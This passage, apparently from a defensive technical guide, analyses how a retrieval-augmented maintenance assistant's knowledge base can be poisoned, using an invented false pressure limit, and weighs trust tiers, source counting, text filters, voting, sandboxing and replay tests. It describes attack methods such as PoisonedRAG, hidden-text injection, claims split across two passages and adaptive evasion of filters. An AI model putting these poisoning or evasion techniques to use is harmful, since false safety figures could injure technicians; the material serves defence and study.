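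The reviewer has to check the figure against something an attacker couldn't have changed through the website. For the A40, that could be the metal plate on the vessel, or an engineer at the supplier, reached on a phone number Keldmoor already had. Rereading the web page or ringing the number on it would not verify the figure.

### Trust tiers

A trust tier is a label that records how much the organisation trusts a chunk's source. Each chunk needs its own label because chunking separates a passage from the page that showed where it came from. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) criticises current vector databases for carrying little information of this kind, and recommends preserving a text's provenance, the record of its origin and handling, from ingestion through to the answer. Keldmoor can store each chunk with its source, collection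 date, hash, last reviewer and tier.

Patil uses five tiers, with weights of 1.0, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. US law and federal regulations are in the highest, public comments in the fourth, and unsigned documents in the lowest. The retriever then multiplies each chunk's similarity score *s* by its tier weight *τ*, raised to a power *α* that sets how much trust counts:

$$s'(q,c)=s(q,c)\times\tau(c)^{\alpha}$$

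Suppose Keldmoor gives its own files a weight of 1.0, the supplier 0.8 and the forum 0.3. An attacker has posted a false limit on the forum, in wording so close to the technician's question that the post scores 0.98. These scores and weights are invented.

| Chunk | Similarity | Weight | Score with α = 1 | Score with α = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service manual: 210 bar | 0.94 | 1.0 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
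| Supplier's manual: 210 bar | 0.96 | 0.8 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Forum post: 260 bar | 0.98 | 0.3 | 0.29 | 0.73 |
| Maintenance plan: repaint the press frame | 0.60 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

With *α* = 1, the value in Patil's tests, the false post falls below an irrelevant chunk about paint, but so would every useful fault report from the forum. With *α* = 0.25, the order is more sensible, but the false post would still reach the top five in this example. Reweighting alone therefore can't prevent the attack without making the forum nearly useless.

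A minimum tier for dangerous questions works better. Patil requires a weight of at least 0.8 for legal and medical questions, 0.6 for financial ones and 0.3 for procedural ones. Keldmoor could restrict pressure questions to its own files and the supplier's manuals, and still use the forum for fault symptoms. For pressure questions, it should exclude the forum before the retriever picks the top five results. Otherwise, false posts could fill all five places, and removing them afterwards would leave the model with no sources.

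This rule depends on software correctly identifying dangerous questions. A technician who types "what can I pump this one up to?" is asking about a pressure limit without using the words "pressure" or "limit", so the software could easily classify the question as routine.

### An approved supplier with an intruder on its site

Suppose someone steals the password of the supplier's web contractor and changes the A40's limit in the online manual to 260 bar. The page is still on the approved list, and the supplier still owns the domain. The hash no longer matches, which shows that the text has changed but not whether an intruder changed it.

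A signature exposes the altered file if an engineer signs each manual with a key kept on a separate computer, but not if the website's publishing software signs every upload automatically, because the intruder's version then gets a valid signature too. The supplier's trust tier adds to the risk by giving the false figure a weight of 0.8, which is enough to pass the minimum for pressure questions. A waiting period helps only if the supplier discovers the break-in before the period ends.

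The remaining checks are the comparison, which flags the change in the pressure limit from 210 to 260, and the reviewer, who asks the supplier's engineer about it. Keldmoor could make this more reliable by treating increases in a pressure limit more strictly than decreases, because a falsely lowered limit rarely causes a burst.

Patil measured a similar case, in which an insider had a valid signing key. With only the signature check in place, 8% of attacks succeeded, or 11% when the attacker had adapted to the defence. These rates were the same as with no defence. Insiders who edited existing documents succeeded 17.5% of the time, even though the full system was in place, probably because Patil's other content checks examined only newly added documents. Patil suggests storing a hash of each approved document, which would at least reveal such edits.

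*Bounded Provisional Visibility* (2026), a study of stores that continuously take in new text, assumes that an attacker may control an approved source. Its design therefore doesn't fully admit a text based on provenance alone.

### Five sites with one origin

When no single source can settle a claim, one test is whether several sources agree on it. The NSA guidance recommends this for web-crawled data, on the grounds that an attacker would then have to poison many websites. But websites copy one another, so a false claim planted on one site may spread to enough others to pass the test.

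Suppose Keldmoor finds five pages that give the A40's limit as 260 bar. Everything about them is invented.

| Page | Where its figure seems to come from |
|---|---|
| Forum thread | The poster gives no source |
| Hobbyist's blog | It links to the forum thread |
| Parts dealer | It repeats the blog's paragraph, including a spelling mistake |
| Second parts dealer | It has the same owner and text as the first |
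| Online encyclopedia | It cites the first parts dealer |

Keldmoor counts origins by connecting two pages if one cites the other, if they share unusual wording or a mistake, or if the same people run both. Pages connected directly or through other pages form a group, and each group counts as one origin. All five pages are in one group, so they provide one piece of evidence, an unsourced forum post.

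If five pages each had a 5% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance of all five being wrong would be 0.05⁵, or about 3 in 10 million. If all five copied one page with a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance would still be 5%.

The correct figure, 210 bar, also has only one origin. It appears in both Keldmoor's service manual and the supplier's manual, but Keldmoor's engineers took it from the supplier. Since each figure has one origin, counting origins can't settle which is right. The supplier's figure deserves more weight because the supplier designed and tested the vessel. If Keldmoor wants a second origin, it needs one with its own evidence, such as an inspection body's test certificate.

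Different wording is weak evidence that pages are independent, since a language model can rewrite one paragraph in five styles within seconds. Keldmoor should therefore count a page as a separate origin only if it shows where its figure came from, such as a test result or a dated letter from the supplier. Naming authorities isn't enough, because one planted document can cite several, as in *ToxicRAG*. Each cited authority should be grouped with the document that cites it until Keldmoor finds the claim in that authority's own publications.

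An automated count of similar documents would be easy to fool in the same way. One of Patil's checks flags a new document if too few existing ones resemble it, so attackers who adapted planted fake supporting documents. A separate check for contradictions with trusted sources caught these attacks. Xu and colleagues note that defences based on agreement often assume that malicious texts are a limited minority, an assumption that copying undermines.

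Official advice also needs to be traced to its source. The agencies' recommendation of consensus closely follows Carlini and colleagues, including the example of an image and caption that appear on many websites, so citing both documents in support of the method would count one source twice.

### Reviewers' hours and lost coverage

Computing time is hardly a concern and costs much less than reviewers' time. Patil estimates that cleaning, hashing and checking a signature takes about 6 milliseconds per document, or ten minutes for 100,000 documents.

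If 1% of Keldmoor's 100,000 public chunks change each week, reviewers must check 1,000 chunks. At three minutes each (an invented figure), that takes 50 hours a week, which is more than one full-time engineer could handle. Someone who reads 200 harmless edits a day will also probably start approving them without much thought.

Ranking by exposure reduces the load. Before indexing a changed chunk, Keldmoor scores it against its technicians' logged questions and a separate list of questions whose wrong answers could injure someone. It then adds up the harm weights of the questions for which the chunk would reach the top five:

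$$\text{priority}(c)=\sum_{q\in Q}w(q)\,\mathbf{1}[\,c\in T(q)\,]$$

Here *w(q)* is the weight Keldmoor gives to a wrong answer to question *q*, say 100 for a possible injury and 1 for a nuisance. The bracketed term is 1 if the chunk would rank in the top five and 0 otherwise. The invented result for one week follows.

| Where the changed chunk would appear | Chunks | Share reviewed | Reviewed | Minutes each | Hours |
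|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the top five for a dangerous question | 60 | All | 60 | 6 | 6 |
| In the top five for ordinary questions only | 240 | One in four, highest priority first | 60 | 3 | 3 |
| In the top five for no question | 700 | 5%, chosen at random | 35 | 3 | 1.75 |

The total is 155 chunks and about 11 hours, even though reviewers spend twice as long as before on each chunk in the dangerous group. The ranking is also hard for an attacker to avoid, because a false A40 page can do harm only if it reaches the top five for the pressure question, and any page that does so goes to a reviewer.

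This holds only for questions on Keldmoor's lists. If the lists have no question about the nitrogen charge, for example, a planted page on that subject could end up in the last group, where it has a 5% chance of review. Keldmoor should word each dangerous question in several ways, and rerun the ranking when technicians start asking about something new. It should also plan for weeks when far more text changes than usual. If the supplier redesigns its website, thousands of chunks may change at once, which would be a good time for an attacker to slip in a false one.

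Stricter checks also reduce coverage. Without the forum, Keldmoor would lose most of its answers about fault symptoms, and an engineer may reasonably accept more risk in those answers than in one about a pressure limit.

### Current official guidance

The 2025 joint guidance is the most detailed official advice on these checks. Besides authoritative sources, hashes and signatures, it recommends a signed, append-only log of every change to the data. For crowd-edited sites, it advises users to accept only snapshots that a trusted party has verified. It also advises organisations that lack the resources to vet web-crawled data not to use it until there are better ways of establishing trust. The guidance is mainly about large training datasets, and Keldmoor's crawl of a few chosen sites is a smaller problem. The advice still applies to the forum, which Keldmoor should keep only if it can spare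 staff to review it.

The later guide from Australia and its partners refers readers to the 2025 document and gives similar advice on trusted sources. It adds that organisations should quarantine and test outside data before moving it to internal systems. RAND's *Data Provenance*, part of the American research institute's AI security guide, lists much the same measures: hashes, signatures and validation through several sources.

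OWASP's (2026) list of top risks, published in August, ranks supply-chain risks fourth, data and model poisoning fifth, and vector and embedding weaknesses ninth, according to SC Media. According to Eric, the poisoning entry covers the whole path from ingestion through storage to training, so it matters even to organisations that train no models. The ranking is a poor measure of how often attacks happen. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection came first for the third time despite relatively few recorded cases.

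### Measured evidence for source checks

There is little measured evidence that source checks reduce poisoning. Xu and colleagues surveyed 135 studies of RAG security up to April 2026. Of the 64 mainly about attacks, 42 covered attacks that begin by poisoning the knowledge base. Only four of the 56 studies mainly about defences covered defences at that stage, and two of those four defences trace poisoned text after it has done damage.

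Patil's test is the clearest measurement, but it was small, with 500 Wikipedia passages, 63 attack documents and 200 questions. The signature check stopped every document from outsiders and forgers, which was almost guaranteed because the system rejected anything without a valid key and those attackers had none. Patil also simulated the signatures. Without any defence, the attacks succeeded only 8–13% of the time, far below the 97% in PoisonedRAG's best-known test, so a defence had little to prevent.

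Patil's content checks, which compare new documents with trusted ones, also stopped all of these attacks without any signatures. The test therefore can't show that signatures add protection once such a comparison is in place. However, the comparison is less effective when the store already contains many poisoned documents. No attacks succeeded with 2% of the existing documents poisoned, but 5.7% succeeded with 5% poisoned, and about 13% with 20% poisoned. Keldmoor has been crawling for some time without these checks, so it should apply them to the text already in its index as well as to new pages.

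*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) provides stronger support. Its most effective defence excluded any document whose hash was missing from a list of known files, without examining the content. It blocked every poisoned chunk. The paper says this agrees with work by J. Liang and colleagues, who found that a simple credibility label was the best of the defences they tested.

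LightRAG, the system in the study, also builds a graph of the people, things and relationships in its documents, with a short description of each. The filter blocked the chunks but not these descriptions, which LightRAG had already written from the poisoned documents. All the attacks that still succeeded came through the descriptions. Keldmoor should therefore finish its checks before any software summarises a document or extracts facts from it.

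Filtering the descriptions too would close that gap, but it would also block more genuine text. When the researchers added a genuine new amendment that wasn't on the list, its wording still reached the model in 14 of 16 measurable cases, always through the descriptions. A filter that covered everything would have blocked the amendment until someone added it to the list. A list of known files can't distinguish a poisoned new document from a real change in the rules, and people often need to look up recent changes most.

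## Screening the text and combining the retrieved passages

A false A40 limit posted on the hydraulics forum can pass source checks, because Keldmoor has approved the forum and anyone may post there. The company can still filter the text itself, checking either all its public chunks before indexing them or only the few that the retriever returns for each question. It can also keep every chunk and change how the model combines them.

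### Odd wording, hidden text and near-copies

The simplest filters look for unnatural wording. They use perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. If the model gives the *i*-th of *n* tokens a probability of *p<sub>i</sub>*, then

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i\Big)$$

A text has a perplexity of 20 if a language model assigns each token a probability of 1/20. Gibberish has a much higher perplexity than ordinary prose, so a perplexity filter is suited to detecting the optimised nonsense passages used in attacks in 2023.

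Perplexity filtering is much less effective against readable false text. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, ran a perplexity filter on PoisonedRAG's published texts for Natural Questions, and it missed all of them. It missed only 6% of the medical texts that they generated from the same template. The result evidently depends on which model wrote the poisoned text and what the clean text looks like. A technician's hurried forum post about a leaking A40 may well have higher perplexity than an attacker's polished one.

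Hidden text is a firmer signal, because the publisher of an honest manual has little reason to hide a sentence about pressure. PhantomText, one of the attacks that Xu and colleagues list, hides text that software picks up when it loads a document. Keldmoor can render each page as a browser would, compare the visible text with the extracted text, and discard anything a visitor couldn't see. This check can't catch a false figure in the visible text.

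Other filters, such as RAGDefender, look for clusters of near-identical passages, since an attacker who plants several texts for one question often makes them alike. *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* (Dekel, Tennenholtz and Kurland, 2026) tested RAGDefender with five retrieved passages on HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from more than one passage. With two planted passages, the filter lowered attack success from 77% to 32%. With one, attack success was 70% with the filter and 68% without it.

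A filter that removes near-duplicate passages will miss a single planted passage, which has no near-duplicate. Keldmoor's two manuals both give the correct A40 limit, and they resemble each other because its engineers copied the figure from the supplier. The filter could therefore remove both manuals and keep the false passage.

### Word density and layered checks

A poisoned text has to match the question and also state the false answer, so it often packs the words of both into a short space. FilterRAG, from Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, measures this. A small language model first answers the question from one passage alone. The filter then counts the words in the passage that resemble a word in the question or in that answer, and divides by the number of different words in the passage:

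$$\text{density}(d)=\frac{\sum_{w\in(q\oplus a)\cap d}\text{freq}(w,d)}{\text{unique}(d)}$$

Here *d* is the passage, *q* the question and *a* the small model's answer, and ⊕ joins the two texts. FilterRAG discards passages with a density of 0.2 or more.

FilterRAG can easily discard a correct passage. Keldmoor's service manual contains the line "Do not charge the A40 above 210 bar." At least three of its eight different words (A40, 210 and bar) match the question or the answer. The density is therefore at least 3/8, or about 0.38, and FilterRAG would discard the line if it were a chunk on its own. In a 300-token chunk, the surrounding text would lower the density, but it would do the same for a false sentence.

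*TRIS* (Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) combines several checks on 50 retrieved passages. A second embedding model sorts the passages into groups, and TRIS keeps only the largest group. An overlap check removes any passage whose opening words nearly repeat the question. Operators can add a consistency check, in which a language model answers the question without using the passages and removes those that strongly contradict its answer, unless there is evidence of a legitimate update.

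*ShieldRAG* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) adds a second search. It first discards passages that share too few or suspiciously many words with the question, and the model answers from each remaining passage separately. It then rewrites the question around each candidate answer and searches again, leaving out the passages it has already used. The model writes the final answer from the new evidence and its own knowledge.

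These are the results against PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions.

| Defence | Model | Attack success without it | Attack success with it | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FilterRAG | GPT-4o | 86% | 3% | 77% under attack, compared with 83% for a clean system with no filter |
| TRIS | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67% | 3% | 74% under attack, compared with 76% for a clean system with no filter |
| ShieldRAG | GPT-4o | 95% | 2% | 94% on clean questions, compared with 82% without it |

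Only ShieldRAG's accuracy figure was measured on a collection with no poisoned text. The other two don't show how much filtering reduces accuracy when nobody is attacking.

The low attack success rates are due in large part to how researchers build their test poison. PoisonedRAG's released software copies the whole target question to the start of every planted text. Kumar and Sahaym examined 21 published evaluations of defences and confirmed that eight used texts with the copied question. Another five used poison with a different giveaway, such as unusual length. They then deleted only the copied question from PoisonedRAG's texts. The retriever still returned 93% of them, but RAGuard, a filter that checks wording and similarity, missed 76% instead of 19%.

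TRIS has the same weakness. Its overlap check alone lowered attack success from 67% to 4%, so the grouping step added almost nothing in that test. When the attacker reworded the question instead of copying it, 32% of attacks succeeded, compared with 45% without TRIS. The consistency check lowered the 32% to 15% but added 16–19 seconds per question.

That check would not help with the A40, because the model has not learned the right limit, but it should do no harm. Bin Munir and colleagues tested it on ten questions about events after the model's training, and it abstained on all ten and removed no clean passages.

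TRIS also depends on the number of retrieved passages. With five, it couldn't group them reliably and 85–93% of attacks succeeded, compared with 3–4% with ten or more. Keldmoor would therefore have to run TRIS on the retriever's 20 candidates, before the reranker reduces them to five.

ShieldRAG's gain in accuracy may come partly from the model's own knowledge, which ShieldRAG prompts the model to supply. GPT-4o answered 90% of these questions correctly without retrieval, more than it did with ordinary retrieval. When Wei and colleagues left this step out, in a test using Llama 3.1 8B and five planted texts per question from a mix of attacks, attack success rose from 5% to 14% and accuracy fell from 77% to 68%. The second search evidently helps even without this step. But if the first search returns both A40 manuals, the second excludes them, and Keldmoor may have no third source.

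ShieldRAG also needs nine model calls per question and takes almost five times as long as an ordinary system. With a smaller Mistral model and a different retriever, it lowered accuracy on clean questions from 79% to 70%.

### Two thousand alarms for nine poisoned chunks

In FilterRAG's tests, two of every four retrieved passages were poisoned, but hardly any chunks in Keldmoor's store would be. Suppose 10 of its 100,000 public chunks are poisoned, and a filter catches 90% of poisoned chunks and wrongly flags 2% of clean ones.

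| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Clean | 2,000 | 97,990 | 99,990 |
| Total | 2,009 | 97,991 | 100,000 |

The filter raises about 2,009 alarms, and 9 of them are real. That is 0.45%, or one in 223. In general, if *r* is the share of poison that the filter catches, *f* the share of clean text it flags, and *π* the share of all text that is poisoned, then

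$$\text{share of alarms that are real}=\frac{r\pi}{r\pi+f(1-\pi)}$$

If half the passages were poisoned, as in FilterRAG's tests, 98% of the same filter's alarms would be real. The share is lower at Keldmoor because the filter screens far more clean text there, not because it is less accurate.

At three minutes per flagged chunk, reviewers would need 100 hours to check them all. If Keldmoor deleted every flagged chunk instead, it would lose 2,000 clean chunks to remove nine poisoned ones, and one poisoned chunk would remain. For half the flagged chunks to be poisoned, the filter could wrongly flag only about 0.009% of clean chunks.

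A filter is more useful on a smaller set, such as the public chunks that change each week. There are about 1,000 of these, so the filter would wrongly flag around 20, which would take an hour to review. Keldmoor could move flagged chunks up the review list rather than delete them.

A filter that runs after retrieval has to remove passages automatically, because no one can review an alarm while a technician waits for an answer. Kumar and Sahaym measured the rate at which several such filters removed clean passages across four collections. The last column multiplies each rate by five.

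| What the filter looks for | Clean passages removed | Expected loss from five clean passages |
|---|---|---|
| High perplexity | 0.3% | 0.02 |
| Near-duplicates | 3.9% | 0.2 |
| Clusters (RAGDefender) | 5.7% | 0.3 |
| Odd wording or similarity (RAGuard) | 9.8% | 0.5 |
| Clusters (TrustRAG's first stage) | 24.4% | 1.2 |
| Contradictions between passages | 42.0% | 2.1 |

The filter with the fewest false alarms missed all of PoisonedRAG's texts. A filter that removes two of five clean passages could easily remove both A40 manuals.

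Twelve of the 21 evaluations gave no false-alarm rate for the setting they used. *GuardRAG* (2026), which describes a newer filter, reports how many clean passages the filter wrongly removes. Keldmoor should still measure the rate on its own chunks, because a threshold that works on one set of texts may not work on another. For example, Kumar and Sahaym set one filter to flag 1% of clean text, and it flagged 10%.

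A defence can also cause false answers. *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) compared answers to the same questions with and without poison, and with and without a defence. The defences prevented some attacks but sometimes introduced the attacker's answer themselves. The best defence also depended on how the researchers scored the answers. Keldmoor can run its 300 marker questions about the T17 bracket and similar parts under the same four conditions.

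### Keeping passages apart inside the model

Sparse attention removes no passages. As a language model processes each token, a mechanism called attention lets it draw on the tokens before it. The retrieved passages follow one another in the prompt, so the model's representation of one passage normally depends on those that came earlier. Dekel and colleagues block this. They define a table *A* in which *A<sub>r,c</sub>* = 1 means that the token at position *r* may draw on the token at position *c*:

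$$A_{r,c}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } c\le r \text{ and } \big(c\in B_T \text{ or } r\in B_C \text{ or } r,c \text{ lie in the same passage}\big)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

*B<sub>T</sub>* is the task instructions, and *B<sub>C</sub>* is the question and any other context. When the model processes a passage, it can use the instructions and that passage, but not the other passages. It still uses everything to generate the answer.

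With one planted passage among five and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, attack success fell from 41% to 17% on Natural Questions and from 68% to 41% on HotpotQA. Accuracy under attack rose slightly on both. The benefit was smaller with two planted passages, where attack success on Natural Questions fell only from 52% to 39%. Adding RAGDefender, which works better when there are several planted passages to compare, reduced it to 16%.

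It isn't obvious why this works. Dekel and colleagues argue that a false passage can distort how the model represents a true one. But in their main tests the planted passage came last, where the genuine passages could affect how the model represented it, but it couldn't affect how the model represented them. Distortion of the genuine passages therefore can't explain those results. The results were similar with the planted passage in other positions.

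Accuracy on clean questions fell, but a short round of extra training restored it. The operator also has to control the model's attention, which is possible with an open model that Keldmoor runs on its own servers but not with one it rents through an API.

### One vote per passage

A stricter separation is to have the model answer the question from each passage, or small group of passages, without seeing the rest. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents a version called RobustRAG. In one variant, software extracts keywords from the answers, counts how many answers contain each keyword, and gives the model only the common ones to write a final answer from. A planted passage can affect only one of the initial answers, whatever it contains.

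Suppose seven passages address the A40 question, six giving 210 bar and one giving 260. The retriever returns a fixed number of passages, so each new planted passage pushes another one out. In the worst case it replaces a correct passage, so 210 loses a vote and 260 gains one.

| Correct passages replaced | Votes for 210 bar | Votes for 260 bar |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 1 |
| 1 | 5 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
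| 3 | 3 | 4 |

Replacing two passages can't flip the result, whatever the attacker writes, but replacing three can. With *c* correct votes and *w* wrong ones, the correct answer survives *m* replacements if

$$c-m>w+m,\qquad\text{or}\qquad m<\frac{c-w}{2}$$

Here (6 − 1)/2 = 2.5, so two is the limit.

This kind of argument lets Xiang and colleagues prove that some answers are safe from any attacker who controls up to a certain number of retrieved passages, even one who knows the defence. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, RobustRAG answered 71% of questions correctly with no attack and could guarantee correct answers to 38% under attack. The team mainly considered one planted passage among ten retrieved. In ordinary tests against known attacks, RobustRAG lowered the attack success rate from over 90% to about 10%.

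The guarantee holds only while useful correct passages outnumber planted ones. Wei and colleagues tested RobustRAG on Natural Questions against a mix of attacks, using Llama 3.1 8B and five retrieved passages.

| Planted texts per question | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, RobustRAG |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 15% |
| 2 | 32% | 30% |
| 3 | 41% | 40% |
| 4 | 55% | 50% |
| 5 | 64% | 58% |

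By contrast, Bin Munir and colleagues also planted five texts per question but retrieved 50 passages, and their simplified copy of RobustRAG lowered attack success from 67% to 2%. The models and attacks differed, but the attacker's share of the retrieved passages probably explains most of the gap. Retrieving more passages helps only if the extra ones answer the question.

At Keldmoor they mostly don't. If both manuals reach the top five and the other three chunks are about something else, the vote on the A40 is two to zero. The formula gives (2 − 0)/2 = 1, so not even one replacement is safe. If a planted post replaces one of the manuals, the vote is tied at one each. For the 35 uncontested questions, a planted page may supply the only vote. Keldmoor could count one vote per origin instead of one per passage. This would stop an attacker from winning with five copies, but the two manuals would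 then share a vote too.

Voting also lowers accuracy when a question needs facts from several passages or when only one passage has the answer. In Wei and colleagues' tests with the same Llama model, RobustRAG lowered accuracy on clean questions from 79% to 56% in Natural Questions and from 55% to 43% in HotpotQA.

For pressure limits, Keldmoor could compare the separate answers instead of taking a vote, and withhold the answer if any passage gives a figure that differs from the manuals' 210 bar. One planted post could then block the answer but couldn't change it, as long as at least one of the five passages still came from a manual.

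### Fluent text and attackers who know the defence

A fluent page on the organisation's own subject is the hardest text to screen. Xu and colleagues describe defences that look for anomalies as poorly matched to newer attacks whose text reads well and fits the collection. The experiments with sparse attention support this. On Natural Questions, 23% of attacks succeeded when the planted passage was as close as possible to the genuine ones in embedding space, compared with 15% when it was as far away as possible.

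A false correction is even harder to screen out. A false notice that the supplier has changed the A40's limit to 260 bar can use the same words as a genuine notice of a change to 190 bar, so a filter that examines only the text has no basis for keeping one and removing the other.

Tests against known attacks also reveal little about how a defence would perform against an attacker who has studied it. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) uses the standard definition of an adaptive attacker as one who knows the defence and optimises against it. Its own test was much milder because the attacker only left out a string that the filter looked for, but the layered defence still did considerably worse. Few defences have been tested even this far. Xu and colleagues single out only two, one of which is RobustRAG.

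Existing adaptive tests vary a lot in strength. Wei and colleagues gave an attacker ShieldRAG's word-overlap limits and up to ten rewrites per question, and attack success on HotpotQA rose from 20% to 27%. The attacker got no feedback from the final answers, so 27% is probably not the worst case. Kumar and Sahaym attacked a filter they had trained themselves, and nearly 98% of the poisoned texts got past it.

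*InceptionRAG* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) describes an attack that splits a false claim across two passages, neither of which states it. Most filters examine passages one at a time or look for an explicit contradiction. The table shows attack success on Natural Questions with Gemini 2.0 Flash when two of the ten passages are planted.

| What the filter looks for | PoisonedRAG | InceptionRAG |
|---|---|---|
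| No filter | 32% | 88% |
| Unusual attention patterns | 17% | 72% |
| Word density (FilterRAG) | 3% | 41% |
| Contradictions between passages | 20% | 57% |
| Text that a language model judges malicious | 9% | 48% |
| Clusters (RAGDefender) | 1% | 29% |

FilterRAG did better on HotpotQA, where it held InceptionRAG's success rate to 15%. A more capable model wouldn't necessarily help, because the attack relies on the model combining the two passages to reach the false answer. Without a filter, the attack succeeded on 46% of questions put to the small Llama 2 7B.

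These figures are for an attacker who can send the target system up to 25 queries per question and read its answers, which Keldmoor's login prevents. Without the tuning to each question that those queries allow, the attack's success rate with no filter fell from 88% to 50%.

Answering from each passage separately and taking a majority vote lowered InceptionRAG's success, because the model never saw the two halves together. It also clearly lowered accuracy on HotpotQA, where the correct answer also depends on combining passages. Keldmoor could use this method for questions about the A40's limit, which a single sentence can answer, but a technician diagnosing a fault may need an answer that combines the manual and two forum threads.

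## Sandboxing public text and the systems that read it

Some false pages will pass every source check and filter, so Keldmoor also has to limit what those pages can do. Sandboxing means isolating untrusted text, or the program reading it, so that it can affect only a limited part of the system. The term covers at least four measures: isolating the program that opens downloaded files, holding new text in a quarantine index until it has been tested, keeping public and internal text in separate indexes, and restricting the tools, network access and memory of a model that has read public text. A vendor who promises to "sandbox web content" may mean only one of these.

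### The program that opens files

Keldmoor's crawler downloads PDFs, and another program opens each one to extract its text. A crafted file can attack that program. Apache Tika, an open-source text extractor, had a flaw rated 10.0, the maximum severity, according to The Hacker News' *Critical XXE Bug CVE-2025-66516* (2025). An attacker exploits this flaw by putting a crafted form inside a PDF. The form uses XML, which lets a file refer to content stored elsewhere, and Tika follows the reference. According to ThaiCERT's *Critical XML External Entity (XXE) Vulnerability Found in Apache Tika*, this could expose internal data, and many document-ingestion pipelines use Tika.

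An earlier notice had named Tika's PDF module, but the flaw was in the core software, so anyone who upgraded only the module was still vulnerable, according to NIST's *CVE-2025-66516 Detail*.

Isolation limits the damage from a missed patch or an undiscovered flaw. The crawler needs the internet but the extractor doesn't, so Keldmoor can run them separately. The extractor runs in a container or virtual machine with no network connection, passwords or internal documents, and converts each file to plain text. PromptRiskDB's *Segmentation of AI Agent Components*, an unofficial copy of an entry in MITRE's ATLAS, recommends building the container from a clean image before each run.

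Keldmoor has to choose how many files each container processes. If one container handles a whole night's downloads, a malicious file that takes it over could change "210 bar" to "260 bar" in the text extracted from the genuine A40 manual later that night. Using a fresh container for each file prevents this. If each container takes two seconds to start, a full rebuild of 10,000 documents (both figures invented) would take about five and a half hours longer, which is tolerable because Keldmoor rarely does one.

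None of this affects an ordinary PDF that gives the wrong limit. The extractor works correctly and passes on "260 bar".

### Replaying questions against a quarantine index

A quarantine index holds new text where live questions can't retrieve it. Testing that text alone would be misleading, because a chunk's effect depends on the chunks it competes with. Keldmoor therefore copies the live index, adds the quarantined text to the copy, and runs its technicians' logged questions against both the copy and the original.

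For each question, Keldmoor should record the index version, the retrieved chunks with their ranks, and which chunks reached the model. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends a similar record for coding agents. This record helps Keldmoor tell whether an answer changed because of new text or by chance. *RAGOps* (2025) warns that the same question can return different documents or answers from one run to the next, so Keldmoor should run the questions through the live index twice to see how much the answers vary without new text.

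If the model received the same five chunks both times, the new text can't have caused a different answer. But a new chunk can change the five without being one of them. It may push an old chunk out of the retriever's 20 candidates and then fail to make the reranker's top five. The test should therefore flag any change in the five, as in this invented result for 2,000 questions.

| Result of the replay | Questions | Next step |
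|---|---|---|
| Same five chunks | 1,850 | None |
| Different chunks, same facts in the answer | 112 | Check a sample |
| Different chunks, different facts in the answer | 38 | A reviewer reads both answers and the new chunks |

Reviewing the 38 changed answers takes about two hours at three minutes each. One is the A40's pressure limit, which a forum post changed from 210 bar to 260. The replay shows only that the answer changed, so the reviewer still has to ask the supplier's engineer whether the new limit is genuine.

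Simple software can compare numbers. For answers in prose, Keldmoor could use a second language model as a judge, as described in *RAG-TESTER* (2026). The paper cautions that an answer may contain extra correct information without being a failure. It also describes negative test cases, which are questions that the documents can't answer. Keldmoor should include some, because if the assistant starts answering a question it used to decline, it may have retrieved a planted page.

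Keldmoor can also write rules about which answers are allowed to change. This is called metamorphic testing in software engineering, and *When Knowledge Changes* (2026) applied it to RAG with 11 kinds of edit to the stored text. Across five datasets, 4.9–10.2% of checks broke a rule, and standard quality metrics missed these faults. For the A40, one rule could be that its limit changes only if the supplier's manual has changed. The forum post breaks that rule. The study made some edits before chunking and others after, and each method exposed faults that the other missed. Keldmoor should therefore send quarantined text through its whole ingestion process rather than just paste it into a prompt.

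Two live runs and one test run, each of 2,000 questions, produce 6,000 answers per batch. Running batches weekly instead of daily would cut the weekly total from 42,000 answers to 6,000, but would delay the average new page by three and a half days.

### The question nobody replays

A replay can reveal problems only in chunks that its questions retrieve. Eric (2026), in *RAG 架構的攻擊面全解* ("The full attack surface of RAG"), showed this with a very small test. The store held an ordinary refund policy and a document containing a hostile instruction. When the retriever returned one chunk, the hostile document stayed out of the prompt in all five runs, so the answers could not have revealed that it was in the store. The document reached the model every time when the retriever returned two chunks.

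Suppose a planted page changes the answer to a share *f* of technicians' questions, and Keldmoor replays *n* questions chosen at random. The chance that at least one of them exposes the page is

$$P(\text{exposed})=1-(1-f)^n$$

If a page affects one question in 1,000, a set of 2,000 questions has an 86% chance of including at least one that it affects. For a page that affects one in 10,000, the chance is only 18%.

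An attacker can deliberately target a narrow case. A page could leave the A40's ordinary limit at 210 bar and give a higher one only for presses in cold stores. Every replayed question about the ordinary limit would still get the right answer. The log also has no questions about equipment that Keldmoor will start servicing next month.

*Same Agent, Different Answers* (2026) studies how answers change as a collection grows. Its main test takes 400 questions in an order fixed beforehand, without filtering them by topic or result. Keldmoor can draw its random sample the same way, so nobody is tempted to leave out awkward questions, and then add its list of dangerous ones.

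It should also report how many new chunks the replay tested. In the invented week described earlier, 700 of 1,000 changed chunks did not reach the top five for any question on Keldmoor's lists, so the replay did not test them. A language model could read each of those 700 and write a question that the chunk seems to answer. For the cold-store page, that would be a question about cold stores. But there may be no trusted earlier answer to compare with, and checking 700 answers at three minutes each would take 35 hours. Keldmoor could reasonably limit this to chunks that mention a pressure, load or temperature, and accept that it will miss some others.

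### Separate indexes and a rule for choosing between them

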